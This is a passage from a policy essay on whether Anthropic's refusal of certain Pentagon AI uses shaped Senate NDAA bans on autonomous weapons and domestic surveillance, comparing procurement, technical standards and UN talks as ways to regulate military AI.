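The timing fits the agenda-setting hypothesis. Anthropic refused in February, and by June a Senate committee had approved bans covering the same two subjects. Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the provisions to "Anthropic Fears". An earlier Just Security article credits the dispute with drawing attention to autonomous weapons, but adds that governments and campaigners had been debating them for more than a decade.

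But a bill that follows a dispute may have other causes. Congress had already begun to tighten its oversight before this dispute became public. Lawfare notes that section 1061 of the previous year's NDAA, which became law in December 2025, gave lawmakers more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. Members of both parties had proposed the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023.

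The Iran war gave lawmakers a more urgent reason to act. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. One strike from that period hit the school in Minab. Trump's June memorandum also raised the prospect of loosening the directive while the committee was writing its bill. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets much of the legislation as an effort to check the Pentagon after arguments over the war and the firing of senior officers. Some pressure came even from the administration, through Vice President J.D. Vance's call for human control over life-and-death decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups echoed that call in a June letter asking the armed services committees for safeguards.

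The sponsors' explanations give little support to the idea that Anthropic prompted them. In the comments Vincent quotes, Gillibrand warns that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails" and Banks talks about adversaries stealing American technology. Neither mentions Anthropic, and the dispute appears only in the background Vincent supplies. Kelly said he voted against the NDAA because of its cost and the war. Politicians don't always say what prompted them to act, and a Republican might avoid seeming to side with a company the president had attacked. Still, the explanation in Bloomberg Law's headline comes from a journalist, not a sponsor.

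The content of the bans is slightly better evidence of Anthropic's influence. The rule on weapons copies a standard that has been in a Pentagon directive since 2012, and the bombing campaign in Iran could by itself explain why senators wanted to make it law. The campaign is a less likely reason for the surveillance ban, which protects people in the United States from tracking and has no counterpart in the directive. Anthropic's refusal probably influenced the surveillance ban more than the weapons rule, though senators had worried about purchased data for years.

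The record also offers little support for the displacement argument. Senators kept pursuing legislation after OpenAI and Google signed contracts that limited both uses. But those limits were weak and critics attacked them immediately, so they can't have reassured many people. The years before the dispute are a fairer test, because Anthropic's restrictions were then in force and attracted little notice. Congress passed no ban on either use in that period, as Gantt would predict. But it hadn't passed one before 2024 either, and the House did vote in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data. Gantt's argument would have better support if lawmakers cited a supplier's terms as their reason for dropping the bans from the final NDAA.

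### Public rules through procurement and standards

Governments can also set public rules through procurement, technical standards and treaties. The table compares these with a supplier's own terms and with the NDAA proposals.

| Limit | Who adopts it | Who can waive or change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contract term | Supplier and Pentagon | The two together, or the Pentagon by switching supplier | The supplier, if it learns of a breach |
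| Senate committee's bans | Congress and the president | Only Congress, but the Pentagon interprets them | Congress, inspectors general, and courts if someone can sue |
| House's updated directive | The Pentagon, on orders from Congress | The Pentagon, within the list Congress sets | The Pentagon, with Congress watching |
| General procurement rules | A legislature or a purchasing department | Whoever adopted them, and often the buyer | The buyer, by refusing or ending a contract |
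| Technical standards | International standards bodies | Anyone whom no law or contract obliges to follow them | Nobody, until a law or contract requires them |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Governments | Any government that stays out | Mostly each government, over its own forces |

Ramos sees procurement as a powerful tool, because public purchasing accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries. A government can require suppliers to explain how their algorithms work, test risky systems before deployment and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. It can also reward companies that meet ethical standards and exclude those that don't. She adds that "legislation must follow", with firm prohibitions on mass surveillance and a rule that AI systems can never be legal persons, so that a human or institution is always responsible.

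Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, seems to take the opposite view. He calls the Anthropic dispute an example of "governance by procurement". He thinks the problem is that governments and companies use private contracts to settle what AI may do, and the people affected have no say and no remedy. He describes reliance on one company's willingness to lose money as "a single point of failure".

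Ramos and Alais disagree less than they seem to. Alais objects to secret deals with individual companies. Ramos wants governments to publish general conditions that every supplier must meet, which would address much of that objection.

The greater difficulty for Ramos is that procurement gives power to the buyer. This works well when a health ministry wants to protect patients from a careless software company, but in the Anthropic dispute the buyer wanted fewer limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order is itself a general procurement rule, and the Pentagon excluded a supplier for having too many restrictions, the opposite of what Ramos proposes. Procurement can restrain a military only if someone outside the military writes the conditions and checks that officials follow them.

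Section 1637 of the Senate draft shows how Congress might keep suppliers from vetoing military uses of AI without itself restricting those uses. The Pentagon would have to hold a competition whenever it buys AI and avoid becoming locked in to one supplier. This would make suppliers easier to replace, which would weaken any company that later tried to impose a red line. Companies also could not train commercial products on government data without permission, and those that did could be fined or lose their contracts. Acquisition officials could grant exemptions from the data rules for national security, but would have to record their reasons.

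#### Alais's case for standards

Alais would rather put human rights into technical standards, which apply across borders. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has catalogued more than 880 standards related to AI. He also cites ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations on managing AI systems responsibly. Countries that neither build AI nor negotiate with its makers can help write standards, and he thinks this is their best means of influence.

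He admits that ISO/IEC 42001 "only constrains actors who are required to use it", which is a serious weakness for military AI because no standards body can make the Pentagon comply. A management standard might make an army document its risks and assign responsibility for them, but it wouldn't forbid a particular weapon. Standards could still help legislators, because a law that requires "rigorous testing" means more if engineers have already agreed what a rigorous test is. Just Security found that the Senate bills mostly leave this open.

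Alais has a stronger argument when he objects that the American debate concerns only Americans. Neither Anthropic's surveillance limit nor the Senate's ban would protect a Kenyan or a German in their own country. He thinks human rights should protect people wherever a system operates, and only an international rule could do that.

### The UN decision of 21 November

According to The Science Diplomat (November 2026), governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

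The talks began long before Anthropic had a product to sell, so they aren't evidence that the dispute prompted public law. They also aren't evidence that company limits delay it, because nobody has suggested that governments held up the talks over a company's contract terms, and disagreement among the military powers is enough to explain the delay.

The conference is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The two that have resisted binding rules both build autonomous weapons. The convention's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. When they failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States and Russia never joined. A similar split over autonomous weapons would produce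 a strict rule that doesn't bind the countries most likely to use them.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval, and a software update can remove that step. The treaty would also cover only weapons, leaving domestic surveillance to each country's own law.

American officials defend their freedom to build autonomous weapons partly by arguing that rivals may build them first. An American statute can only make that worry worse, and a supplier's limits cannot reduce it. An international rule that also bound Russia and China would reduce it, if each side could tell whether the others were complying.
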